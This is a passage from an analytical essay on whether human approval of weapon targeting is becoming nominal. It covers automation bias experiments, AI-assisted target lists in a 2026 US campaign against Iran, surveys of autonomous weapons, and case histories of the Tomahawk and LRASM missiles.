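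In *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, written for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Kayser (2021) predicts a gradual change with no "watershed moment". Cheaper parts, smaller electronics and longer battery life let manufacturers extend flights and add target types one step at a time. Kayser quotes the developer of the Marker, an experimental Russian ground robot, who foresees "a gradual reduction in the role of the operator". For now, the Marker designates a target and the operator approves the attack.

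Kayser does not claim that all ten weapons in the paper are autonomous, and accepts that many loitering munitions reportedly need an operator's approval. He suggests this is because targets on land are surrounded by civilians and other objects, which makes a strike at an uncertain time and place riskier there than at sea or in the air. The prediction of gradual change is plausible, but testing it requires comparing successive versions of the same weapon, because a version that still needs approval could be either a step toward one that doesn't or a stable design.

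### How approval becomes nominal

Approval can lose its content through speed, volume or trust in the software, and the three often occur together.

Speed matters when it leaves a person too little time to check. An air defence crew may have seconds to decide whether a track on a screen is a missile. If accepting the computer's classification is the only way to respond in time, the crew's consent adds little to the decision.

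A large number of targets has the same effect even when no single decision is urgent. If ten officers each work 12 hours a day and together must review 400 targets a day, they have 18 minutes of one officer's time per target. If the number rises to 4,000 with the same staff, they have less than two minutes. Readers can therefore tell little about the quality of review from the number of targets unless they also know how many people did the reviewing and what else those people had to do.

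Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability justifies. It produces errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research that found more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. That makes sense, because a reviewer who has checked 200 correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Better software can therefore make fewer bad recommendations but also lead people to check less carefully for the ones that remain.

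An organisation can also make human approval a formality without anyone being biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that its standing procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They discuss Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the important human decision was to set a threshold for a whole class of people, and staff who approved individual names may have been applying it rather than judging each case afresh.

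### Air defence crews

The main evidence from real weapons comes from an earlier study. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined four that had been involved in shooting down civilian airliners or friendly aircraft. The cases include Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, and Patriot missiles that hit allied aircraft in 2003.

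Bode and Watts found that operators had moved from "active control to passive supervision" as machines took over more tasks. They call the remaining role "minimal but impossibly complex". The crew has little to do much of the time, but in a crisis they have to work out whether a fast and complicated system has made a mistake, often without having followed the steps that led to its conclusion.

In their view, a crew's control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system identifies targets and where it is known to fail, know enough about the situation around them, and can question the system's output. They must also be able to abort. A crew that could abort but had no way of telling a good classification from a bad one would have only nominal control.

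The Patriot accidents show how people can lose the choice of target. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute two of them, which killed three people, partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The crews' organisation routinely defaulted to the automated settings, so the machine's mistakes and its users' habits reinforced each other.

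At least 89 militaries operate air defence systems. Bode and Watts argue that decades of use have made a small human role seem normal, even though no government has openly defended it. Diplomats may therefore agree that humans must keep "meaningful" control while armies continue to treat much less control as enough. Kayser and Pletsch, by contrast, regard the older defences as comparatively unproblematic.

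Bode and Watts's case studies are good evidence that supervision can fail but poor evidence of how often it does, because they chose systems that had been in accidents. The cases also differ in whether the machine or the crew made the mistake. Kahn and colleagues read the 1988 USS Vincennes disaster as the reverse of automation bias. By their account, the ship's Aegis computer correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, used their own judgement and rejected the identification.

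### Experiments on trust in software

Experiments can measure how often people follow bad advice, which accident reports cannot. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wing and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw only part of the aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to answer.

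In most rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed team member and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for people with the most. These figures count every change, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on the software and not just mistakes.

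In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors of commission in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets abandoned a correct answer for the algorithm's wrong one in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516), against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group (143 of 1,592).

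Those percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the algorithm was right and nobody could make this mistake. When Kahn and colleagues restricted the analysis to wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that the advice misled cadets 8.3 per cent of the time and members of the public 18.2 per cent of the time.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they say their design cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They scored 77 per cent in practice, while the public scored 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options. The adjusted estimate accounts for practice scores, but the two groups took the survey three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

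Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in about 44 per cent of rounds and the public in about 45 per cent, and conclude that distrust of algorithms was more common than excessive trust. Relying on this result would be a mistake.

The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which gives about 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the number analysed. The 44 per cent therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and kept an answer the algorithm agreed with. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

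The experiments differ from real targeting in ways that probably matter more. Participants identified the aircraft before they saw any advice, so they had a judgement to defend. An officer reviewing a software-generated list often sees the recommendation first. Participants also did ten rounds rather than hundreds, and nobody died if they were wrong. These differences could make automation bias worse in practice, but militaries can also have several people check a target, which the experiments did not test.

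### Target lists in the war against Iran

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest recent case of software helping to draw up target lists. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the total had passed 13,000 by the one-month mark.

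The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, was at the centre of the process. It combines satellite images, sensor data and other intelligence to identify possible targets and rank them. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official used Maven to turn a detected threat into a plan of attack, compare the available weapons and lay out options for a commander. Anthropic's language model Claude worked inside Maven, but accounts of its role vary. The Washington Institute calls it an additional "reasoning layer", while Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports, says it recommended targets, supplied coordinates and set priorities.

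All of this happens before anyone launches a munition. If a commander approves a building from the list and a missile flies to its coordinates, a human is in the loop. The war is therefore weak evidence that weapons are selecting targets, no matter how much software helped produce the list. It is relevant to whether the commander's approval was nominal.

The pace makes that a reasonable worry. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. But planners can prepare a war's opening strikes weeks or months ahead, so the interval between strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing them. Later figures are better evidence, because prepared lists run down and new targets have to be found. Newsmax cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

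The time available for each target depends as much on staffing as on pace. Kahn and colleagues report that before the Iran war, the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If 20 people worked 12 hours a day and handled 400 targets daily, each target would get 36 minutes of one person's time, for everything from finding it to checking for civilians. The example is hypothetical and doesn't indicate how many people worked on Iran, but it shows that a review could be cursory even if it took much longer than a few seconds.

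O'Connor reports that former officials thought the software had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that militaries were using such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. These are informed opinions about the pace of the war, but neither is based on watching officers approve targets.

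A ranked list can also shape a choice in ways that no approval step will catch. Commanders can reject a target the software proposes, but they can't easily consider one it left out or ranked 900th. The West Point experiment measured only whether people followed bad advice, so it doesn't estimate this effect.

The deadliest known error of the war shows how hard it is to assign blame to software. Money.bg reports preliminary Pentagon findings that an American Tomahawk missile probably hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The strike reportedly relied on outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images indicate that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. A Ukrainian drone developer cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting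 push* (Livingstone, 2026) thinks the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

If the preliminary account is right, the missile hit where people had aimed it, and the fault lay in old data that nobody had corrected. That suggests people failed to check the data properly, as critics of nominal approval would expect. It does not establish that AI proposed the school, since an analyst working from a paper file could have passed on the same coordinates.

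### Replies to the critics

Defenders of current practice reply that a loitering munition's ability to attack without permission is not evidence that its users ever allow it to. Bode and Watts accept this for most of the weapons they studied, and note that it is unclear whether anyone has used even the Harpy in its autonomous mode. This is a sound reply to anyone who infers from a weapon's advertised capabilities that machines are choosing targets. But because of secrecy, the lack of public evidence of autonomous attacks does little to show that operators approve every attack.

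Defenders also point out that people make mistakes without software. Kahn and colleagues attribute mistakes to the Vincennes crew, and Work describes misidentifications by troops in Afghanistan. But that doesn't mean software improves matters. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the AI reduced it. The timing does not prove that the software caused the rise, and accuracy is a separate question from whether people still choose the targets.

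The most important reply is that even poor human review differs from none, because an officer who has two minutes to review a target can still refuse it, ask for another image or notice a playground. A commander can also give that officer more time, and investigators can ask why the officer agreed. None of this is possible when a weapon finds and attacks an object on its own. The difference shrinks, however, if the officer never refuses anything. A military that approves every recommendation would also lose little by removing the approval step, so nominal approval may make it easier to hand selection to the weapon later.

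Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object to the standard of "meaningful human control" because they argue it assumes machines that need close management. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation, sets limits and accepts a level of risk, then trusts subordinates to make local decisions. Commanders have never picked every target personally, so they consider it unreasonable to require this when some subordinates are machines. The comparison describes a commander's job fairly, but when a machine picks a target instead of a human subordinate, no person has chosen it. Hepworth and colleagues give a reason to accept that change, but they don't show that it hasn't happened.

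### How to tell the two claims apart

One simple trial that would help separate the claims is to have an operator withhold approval. If the weapon attacks anyway, it selected the target. If it circles, returns or crashes without attacking, the operator's approval was necessary, however well or badly considered that approval might be. Losing the radio link can create the same test by accident. After a real attack, investigators could answer the same question from flight records that showed what the operator had marked, when the last command arrived and what the weapon hit.

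In the other, a supervisor adds false targets to a list during an exercise, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and provides enough information for a careful reviewer to spot them. Reviewers who reject most of the false targets and keep most of the real ones are exercising judgement. If they approve both at about the same rate, their approval is nominal, even though no weapon could have attacked without it.

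A low rejection rate would not be enough on its own to show that people are losing the choice. If 950 of 1,000 recommendations are correct, a reviewer who approves all of them without looking will be right 95 per cent of the time, and a careful reviewer will reject only about 50. A more useful measure is how many of the 50 incorrect recommendations the reviewer catches, and how that number changes as the list gets longer and the time for each target gets shorter.

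## What surveys of existing weapons show

Tests of that kind examine one weapon or one staff at a time. Between 2015 and 2023, several researchers instead listed existing weapons by what each can do without human input. Their counts establish that automation is widespread. They are much weaker evidence on whether people are losing the choice of target, because the researchers did not design them to measure that.

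### How widespread automation is

Heather Roff, then a research scientist at Arizona State University, compiled a dataset after the ICRC asked for more information about weapons already in service. Until then, diplomats at the UN talks had kept returning to two or three examples, such as the Harpy, according to *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016).

Roff listed 284 weapon systems deployed by five leading arms exporters (Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany) and made by their main manufacturers. Using public information, she recorded whether each system had each of about 20 capabilities, including navigation, homing, target identification and firing. She then combined the answers into three indices. "Self-mobility" covers a system's ability to move by itself, "self-direction" relates to identifying targets, and "self-determination" covers setting goals,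 planning and communicating.

Most guided weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had self-determination. Homing was the earliest targeting function and had become common. Newer development focused on communications, target identification (including telling friend from enemy), and systems that learn or change their plans after deployment. Roff concluded that militaries would give weapons "more things and vaguer tasks" to do.

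Giving weapons vaguer tasks could move target selection to the weapon. But Roff was describing where she thought weapons were heading, and data that record only whether a weapon has navigation or homing can't confirm it.

Roff defines homing as "the capability of a weapons system to direct itself to follow an ..." as quoted in Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*. The definition doesn't specify who or what identified the target. Roff gives the example of the Buk missile that shot down Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. The crew may have misread their radar and mistaken the airliner for a military transport. If so, people selected the wrong target, and the missile followed it as designed.

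Press coverage blurred this distinction. According to The Fiscal Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence Gaining the Upper Hand in the US Military?*, the survey showed that American forces used AI more often to replace human operators, and increasingly their decisions, than to help them. That may be true of steering or navigation, but it doesn't show that machines were choosing targets.

Israel is not among the five exporters in Roff's sample, so the dataset leaves out Israeli-made loitering munitions, including the Harpy. It therefore can't show how common such weapons are worldwide.

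Roff considers "human in the loop" an unhelpful phrase. She argues that people always decide to use a weapon, and that nobody expects an autonomous plane to leave its hangar and go to war on its own. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes offered diplomats other things to look for, including predictable technology, accurate information for the user and a chance for a person to intervene in time. A list of onboard functions can help in judging predictability but reveals little about what a particular user knew.

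Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen assembled a larger dataset at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). By April 2017 it covered 381 military systems from 12 countries, of which 175 were armed, 195 unarmed and 11 unclear. They looked for at least three independent sources on each system and graded the reliability of what they found.

Designers had automated movement most often, in 277 of the 336 systems that could move. Targeting came second. At least 154 systems, or 40 per cent, used software for some part of finding, tracking, ranking or attacking targets. The researchers included only systems with at least one autonomous function and did not try to list them all, so the 40 per cent figure is not an estimate for the world's weapons.

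### Software that advises and software that attacks

The 154 systems with automated targeting differ in what happens once the software has found something. Boulanin divides them as follows:

| Role of the targeting software | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Advises a person, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Advises a person, but may also be able to attack alone | 31 |
| Can attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
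| Finds targets but carries no known weapon | 24 |

The 49 systems that can attack alone make up 28 per cent of the armed systems in the dataset. If all 31 unclear cases could do so too, the share would rise to 46 per cent. Most of the unclear cases are air defence systems.

Most of the 49 weapons protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming fire. The American Phalanx gun, for example, uses radar to determine whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and how fast it is moving. It fires only at objects within a range of speeds that the crew can adjust.

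Active protection systems do a similar job for tanks and leave even less time for a person to act. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. All 17 models in the dataset can detect, select and attack a projectile by themselves. Only seven were in use in 2017, and six others had completed development but never entered service.

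These weapons do select targets in their automatic modes, but they have done so for decades. Engineers built the first automatic air defence system during the Second World War, and the oldest model still in use in 2017 dated from 1957. A long list of such systems mainly shows how long machines have been selecting targets of this kind.

In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that employed or were developing a defensive system with a human on the loop. They stressed that militaries had used these systems narrowly. The systems protect vehicles and bases with people in them, and they fire at missiles, rockets or aircraft, not at individual people. Operators watch in real time and are close enough to cut the power if the software fails.

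These limits are a good reason not to count the 30 countries that have missile defences as having robot soldiers. They are less reassuring when the target is an aircraft, which may have hundreds of people aboard.

Two years later, Boulanin reported that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems. The two surveys counted different things, so the higher figure does not show that the technology had spread to three times as many countries. Scharre and Horowitz counted systems with supervised autonomous modes, including those for vehicles, while SIPRI's map of air defences covers both "automatic" and "semi-automatic" systems. Both surveys also count a country with one such system on one ship the same as a country with hundreds.

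### Guided and loitering weapons

Weapons that search for enemy targets are more relevant to the dispute than weapons that intercept incoming missiles. But SIPRI's dataset excludes guided munitions, because covering them in detail would have required a separate study.

Boulanin discusses a sample of them anyway and concludes that the vast majority use automation only to reach a target or location that a person assigned. He names a few exceptions, including the British Dual-Mode Brimstone and the Norwegian Naval Strike Missile. A crew can give a Brimstone an area and a type of target after judging whether civilians or friendly troops might be there. The missile then searches for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. A crew can also pick a vehicle and guide the missile to it with a laser, so a single entry for "Brimstone" would have to cover both methods.

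The exclusion matters to any study of trends because guided munitions are now a large part of air war. They made up 6 per cent of munitions in the 1990–91 Gulf War, and by 2014 American forces were using them in 96 per cent of their strikes in Syria. The first figure counts munitions and the second counts strikes, so the exact increase is uncertain.

Counts of loitering munitions appear to show rapid growth. Scharre and Horowitz found one operational model in 2015, the Harpy. In 2017, Boulanin identified four that could find and attack targets on their own, all Israeli: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, describe 24.

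Much of the difference comes from definitions. Scharre and Horowitz used the term only for weapons that find their own targets. SIPRI's four come from a longer list of weapons, most of which people operate by remote control. That list omits weapons that can't loiter for more than 30 minutes, such as the small American Switchblade, which could stay up for ten. Watts and Bode include two versions of the Switchblade, along with weapons that had not yet entered service.

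Watts and Bode sort their 24 models by intended target. Three attack radars, eight attack armoured vehicles and 13 attack people. They worked from manufacturers' brochures, defence ministry publications, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media. Each entry lists the range, endurance and sensors, and describes what the weapon may be able to do without human input.

The entries describe these features in words rather than with a yes or no, so it is hard to count how many of the 24 can attack without approval. The Harpy's entry is clear enough, since its manufacturer advertises it as fully autonomous. According to the entry for Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, another radar hunter, analysts think it could "possibly" operate without a human in the loop. The Mini Harpy can reportedly attack a radar by itself but relies on human guidance when it uses its camera against other targets. Any total would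 depend on whether "possibly" counts as a yes and whether one autonomous mode is enough.

Watts and Bode also warn that they "cannot claim to know whether these capabilities have been fielded." Claiming that most new loitering munitions select their own targets would require a precise count of those that do, but Watts and Bode can argue without one that long searches leave operators knowing less about the eventual target.

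### Why the counts are weak evidence of a trend

Each survey counts weapons at roughly one moment, and putting the counts in date order does not reveal a trend when the definitions keep changing. A list of weapons in service also leaves out retired ones, such as the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could search for ships in the 1980s and left the American inventory in the 1990s. Leaving out such weapons makes the past look more like a time when people chose every target.

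The dates when weapons appeared are more informative than the totals. According to Boulanin, engineers developed the first loitering weapons in the late 1980s and early 1990s, mostly large ones designed to attack air defences. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States started work on models that could attack autonomously but later cancelled them, partly because of controversy over automated targeting. A new generation of smaller weapons for ground troops followed in the late 2000s. By 2017, people operated most loitering weapons remotely, and newer versions of the Harpy had gained a human-in-the-loop mode.

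This suggests that loitering weapons as a class moved toward human target selection between about 1990 and 2017. The pattern is rough because nobody measured the share year by year, and it ends before drones became so important in Ukraine. Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites later reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight. The older counts cannot show whether the pattern has since reversed.

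Another weakness is that researchers usually record what a weapon can do rather than how soldiers use it, which is much harder to find out. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II, a gun turret that guards a perimeter, to carry out every step of an attack by itself. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and then give the order to fire. DODAAM says all its customers use that mode.

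SIPRI also lists the Harop among weapons that can attack on their own. Azerbaijan used it in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 to hit six targets, including a bus carrying Armenian volunteers. A human was reportedly in the loop, so these strikes are probably not evidence that weapons were choosing targets in that conflict. A weapon could also be counted as human-controlled when it is choosing targets itself, because DODAAM may not know if a customer changes the gun's settings.

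Researchers often have to rely on manufacturers, who want to impress buyers without alarming critics. Boulanin, citing only the company, reports Kongsberg's claim that the chance of its Naval Strike Missile inadvertently attacking a civilian ship is close to zero. Even basic specifications can differ between sources, and a weapon's rules for choosing a target will be harder to establish. Scharre and Horowitz give the Harpy a range of 500 kilometres and a flight time of at least 2.7 hours, while Watts and Bode, citing the manufacturer, give 200 kilometres and nine hours. The manufacturer's page may describe the newer Harpy NG, for which SIPRI also lists nine hours.

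The counts also give every model equal weight, however many a military buys or fires. Taiwan planned to build 104 Chien Hsiangs, and the weapon has one entry in the catalogue, as it would if Taiwan had planned 10,000. Suppose an army has ten models of drone. Nine select their own targets, and the army fires each of them ten times. The tenth attacks only targets that a person has picked, and the army fires it 10,000 times. A survey of models would find that 90 per cent select their own targets, although those models carried out less than 1 per cent of the attacks. A survey could also understate how often weapons choose, if the army mostly fired the models that select their own targets.

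### How a score can rise while people keep choosing

A hypothetical anti-tank missile illustrates another difficulty with adding up automated functions. Before each launch, the crew marks one tank on a screen. The missile gets one point for each of five functions it performs without human input: homing, navigation, target identification, route planning and communication with other missiles.

| Version | Automated functions | Score | Who selects the target |
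|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 1 | Homing | 1 | The crew |
| Mark 2 | Homing, navigation | 2 | The crew |
| Mark 3 | Homing, navigation, target identification | 3 | The crew |
| Mark 4 | All five | 5 | The crew |

The score rises from one to five as later versions automate more tasks. Mark 2 finds its own way to the area where the crew saw the tank. Mark 3 checks that the vehicle ahead matches the one the crew marked, and Mark 4 can also change its route and signal to other missiles which tank it is about to hit. In every version, a missile that works properly attacks either the tank the crew marked or nothing.

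Now suppose another crew fires a Mark 2 into a valley to hit the first hot engine it detects. Its score is still two, but the missile selects the target. By score alone, this use seems less of a threat to human choice than the Mark 4, but it is a greater one. To detect such a change, a survey would have to record, for each way of using the missile, what the crew had picked out at its last decision before impact.

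## How target selection changed between versions of the same weapon

Comparing successive versions of one weapon avoids some of these problems. Much of the design stays the same, so it is easier to see which tasks a machine took over and what a person had selected when they made the last decision before impact. Four weapon families have enough of a public record to compare: the American Tomahawk cruise missile, the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) together with the missile it was developed from, the Israeli Harpy, and the British Brimstone.

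### Tomahawk

The U.S. Navy had a Tomahawk that could search for ships two decades before it had one that could receive new instructions in flight. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile became operational on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The crew launched it in the general direction of an enemy ship that might be several hundred miles away. According to the specialist reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the missile began flying a serpentine pattern some distance short of the ship's expected position. It searched for radar signals from ships and used its own radar to lock on to a target.

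The missile had to search because the ship would have moved during the flight. At about 800 kilometres an hour, the speed the think tank CSIS gives for the ground-launched Tomahawk, a flight of 400 kilometres takes half an hour. In that time a warship doing 55 kilometres an hour can travel 27.5 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres.

The crew meant to hit a particular ship, but the anti-ship Tomahawk had little means of recognising it. The missile's radar guidance was very similar to that of the Harpoon, another American anti-ship missile. Defense Media Network's *LRASM* reports that during the Cold War, anti-ship missiles more than once missed their targets or were diverted by decoys, and went on to hit other vessels. Gulf News' *'Smart bombs' that can pick whom to kill* recounts a 1988 test in which a Harpoon without a warhead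 struck an Indian freighter that had strayed onto the range and killed a member of its crew. The crew firing a Tomahawk had in effect chosen what it would hit if the intended ship was alone in the search area, but if other ships were nearby, the missile could end up selecting the target.

The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s, and the reason is unclear. Gulf News places the withdrawal after a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, and *rgm-109 tomahawk ugm tlam*, a page on the enthusiasts' site Seaforces Online, gives the year as 1994. A treaty did eliminate the ground-launched Tomahawk, which carried a nuclear warhead, but the anti-ship version was conventional and was launched from ships and submarines. The timing doesn't show that the treaty caused the withdrawal, or that the Navy objected to a missile that could choose which ship to attack.

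The Tomahawks that stayed in service were land-attack missiles, which flew to a place that people had picked. Engineers developed this better-known version alongside the anti-ship missile, which Scharre and Horowitz warn "bears no functional relation" to it despite the shared name.

Block IV, a land-attack version that entered the fleet in 2004, kept that arrangement and added a satellite link. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* says a crew can switch the missile to any of 15 pre-programmed targets or send it to new GPS coordinates. The missile can also wait over a target area, for hours according to its manufacturer, RTX.

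Long flight time lets the Harpy find radars that nobody has picked, but it gives the people using a Block IV Tomahawk longer to choose a target, because the missile waits for a person to send coordinates. The Tomahawk gained endurance and a more flexible route between 1982 and 2004, and people had more control over its target at the end of that period than at the beginning.

The Navy later wanted an anti-ship Tomahawk again. In June 2012 it announced plans for a contract to add sensors and "targeting correlation algorithms" to Block IV, according to *BGM-109 Tomahawk Block IV*. The current project is the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, or Block Va, which RTX says can hit moving targets at sea. NAVAIR (2021) lists it as a future addition to Block V, a modernised Block IV that still accepts target updates in flight.

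19FortyFive, a defence news site, reports that the Tomahawk's new seeker is meant to work with a radio link that sends updates as the target moves. If a person keeps updating the position of one ship until the seeker has it in view, that person has selected the target. But it is unknown how the seeker distinguishes one ship from another, or what the missile does if the updates stop. If the missile then searches for the nearest match, it will have a better sensor than the 1982 version but behave in much the same way.

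### LRASM's parent missile and the 2013 tests

Lockheed Martin built LRASM from the JASSM-ER, an air-launched cruise missile that flies from one programmed point to the next. Artie Mabbett, who managed the project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told FlightGlobal that engineers had taken such a missile and "added brains to it". The new sensors were meant to let it detect, track and attack a ship with little advance information. The designers expected an enemy to jam GPS and radio links, and to threaten the aircraft that would normally report where the ships were.

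The missile therefore took over finding a moving ship. Whether it also took over target selection depends on what its users tell it to look for. People began arguing about this at the time of its first flight tests.

On 27 August 2013, a B-1 bomber released a prototype anti-ship missile off southern California. According to DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013), the missile followed a planned route for about half the distance, then switched to autonomous guidance. It found a moving, unmanned target ship 260 feet (about 80 metres) long and hit it with an inert warhead. A fighter followed the missile throughout the flight.

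DARPA describes only one target ship. Defense Media Network describes three moving ships, stacked with cargo containers to look like escort vessels and fitted with transmitters that imitated enemy equipment. The missile detected all three by their transmissions, identified the desired one, and locked on to it with an infrared sensor. It struck within several feet of the programmed point. Mabbett said the missile had detected all the targets but engaged only the one "we had told it to".

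In Markoff's better-known account, the missile lost contact with its pilots and then "decided" which ship to attack. He wrote that this happened on a "bright fall day", which does not fit a test in August.

In a second test on 12 November, the missile received target updates over a data link, then changed to autonomous guidance and identified the target with its own sensors, according to Lockheed Martin (2013). This flight fits Markoff's account, in which pilots lost contact with the missile, better than the August flight does. The three ships, however, are documented for August. Markoff may have combined the two flights, or there may have been three ships in November as well. DARPA's *LRASM Prototype Scores 2nd Successful Flight Test* (2013) reports that both missiles used their own sensors to detect and hit their targets, but doesn't establish how many ships were present in November.

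### Whether LRASM selected its target

Mabbett's remark is the best public evidence about who chose the ship in August, and it suggests that people did. He had an interest in presenting the missile as under human control, but he also had direct knowledge of the test. Markoff's word "decided" describes the missile's part in the same event, which was to identify which of three ships matched the instructions people had written.

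Mabbett didn't say what form the instructions took. The engineers might have programmed the missile to hit the ship carrying a particular transmitter. Only one of the three ships would then have matched, and the missile's task would have been to recognise a ship that people had already picked. They might instead have given it a ranking rule, such as attacking the largest warship in the group. The missile would then have picked the ship using a rule that people had chosen.

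The difference hardly mattered on a test range, because the engineers knew where all three ships were and could predict which one any rule would pick. It could matter a great deal in a war. Suppose a crew launches at a fleet last seen an hour ago, and a larger ship has joined it since. A missile searching for one particular ship would ignore the larger one, while a missile with the ranking rule would attack it, even though the crew didn't know it was there.

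The Pentagon classed LRASM as semi-autonomous and argued that people were involved enough in its targeting. DARPA and Lockheed declined to explain how the missile selects targets because the information was classified, according to Markoff's article in Gulf News. Gubrud had asked DARPA officials in December 2013 whether the missile was an autonomous weapon, but they did not answer.

Gubrud relied partly on a promotional video from Lockheed. He says it shows the missile steering round an unexpected threat, searching for an enemy fleet, identifying the one ship it will attack and planning its final approach, all without contact with a person. He wants a treaty to ban such weapons outright. The video is good evidence of how much the missile automates but weaker evidence about who selects the target, since the missile could do everything shown while looking for a ship that a person had named.

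Others took positions in between. Scharre told Markoff it was "valid to ask if this crosses the line". *Missile Systems and Human Control*, published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records his think tank's position that people select the targets of such missiles. Human Rights Watch called the missiles "precursors" of fully autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey, who chaired a group of scientists working on robot arms control, wanted independent analysis of new versions of current systems. Such analysis would have been the most useful contribution to the dispute, because nobody outside the programme could check what information the missile's users could give it.

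Later descriptions do not settle whether a person or the missile selects the ship. Defense Media Network says the missile can hit specific types of enemy ship, "potentially down to individual hull numbers". A person selects the ship only if users can specify a hull; otherwise, the missile selects among the ships of the specified type within its reach. NAVAIR currently describes "semi-autonomous" guidance and "specific targets" but does not say how specific the target must be.

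Two Lockheed managers gave Air & Space Forces Magazine different impressions of the missile's guidance. Frank St. John said the missile would fly to a preset area and look for its specific target autonomously. Dick Tate, the programme manager, described "man-in-the-loop" guidance in the last part of the flight. This would require a working link to an operator, which is hard to reconcile with a missile built to fly without one, though Tate may have been describing an optional mode.

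Sources disagree on the missile's range, which affects how large an area it might have to search. Defense Media Network gives 620 miles (1,000 kilometres), while Tate put it closer to the basic JASSM's range of about 200 miles (320 kilometres). At 800 kilometres an hour, the shorter flight lasts about 24 minutes and the longer one 75. If the missile receives no updates, a ship moving at 55 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,500 square kilometres after the shorter flight and 15,000 after the longer one. The larger area is more likely to contain other ships that match a loose description.

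The Air Force integrated LRASM in 2019, according to The War Zone. People appear to have selected the target in the August 2013 test, but nobody outside the programme can say whether they always will, because what Air Force crews can specify before launch remains unknown.

### Harpy and Harop

The original Harpy selects its own targets. Israel has sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. Scharre and Horowitz note an allegation that China reverse-engineered its own version.

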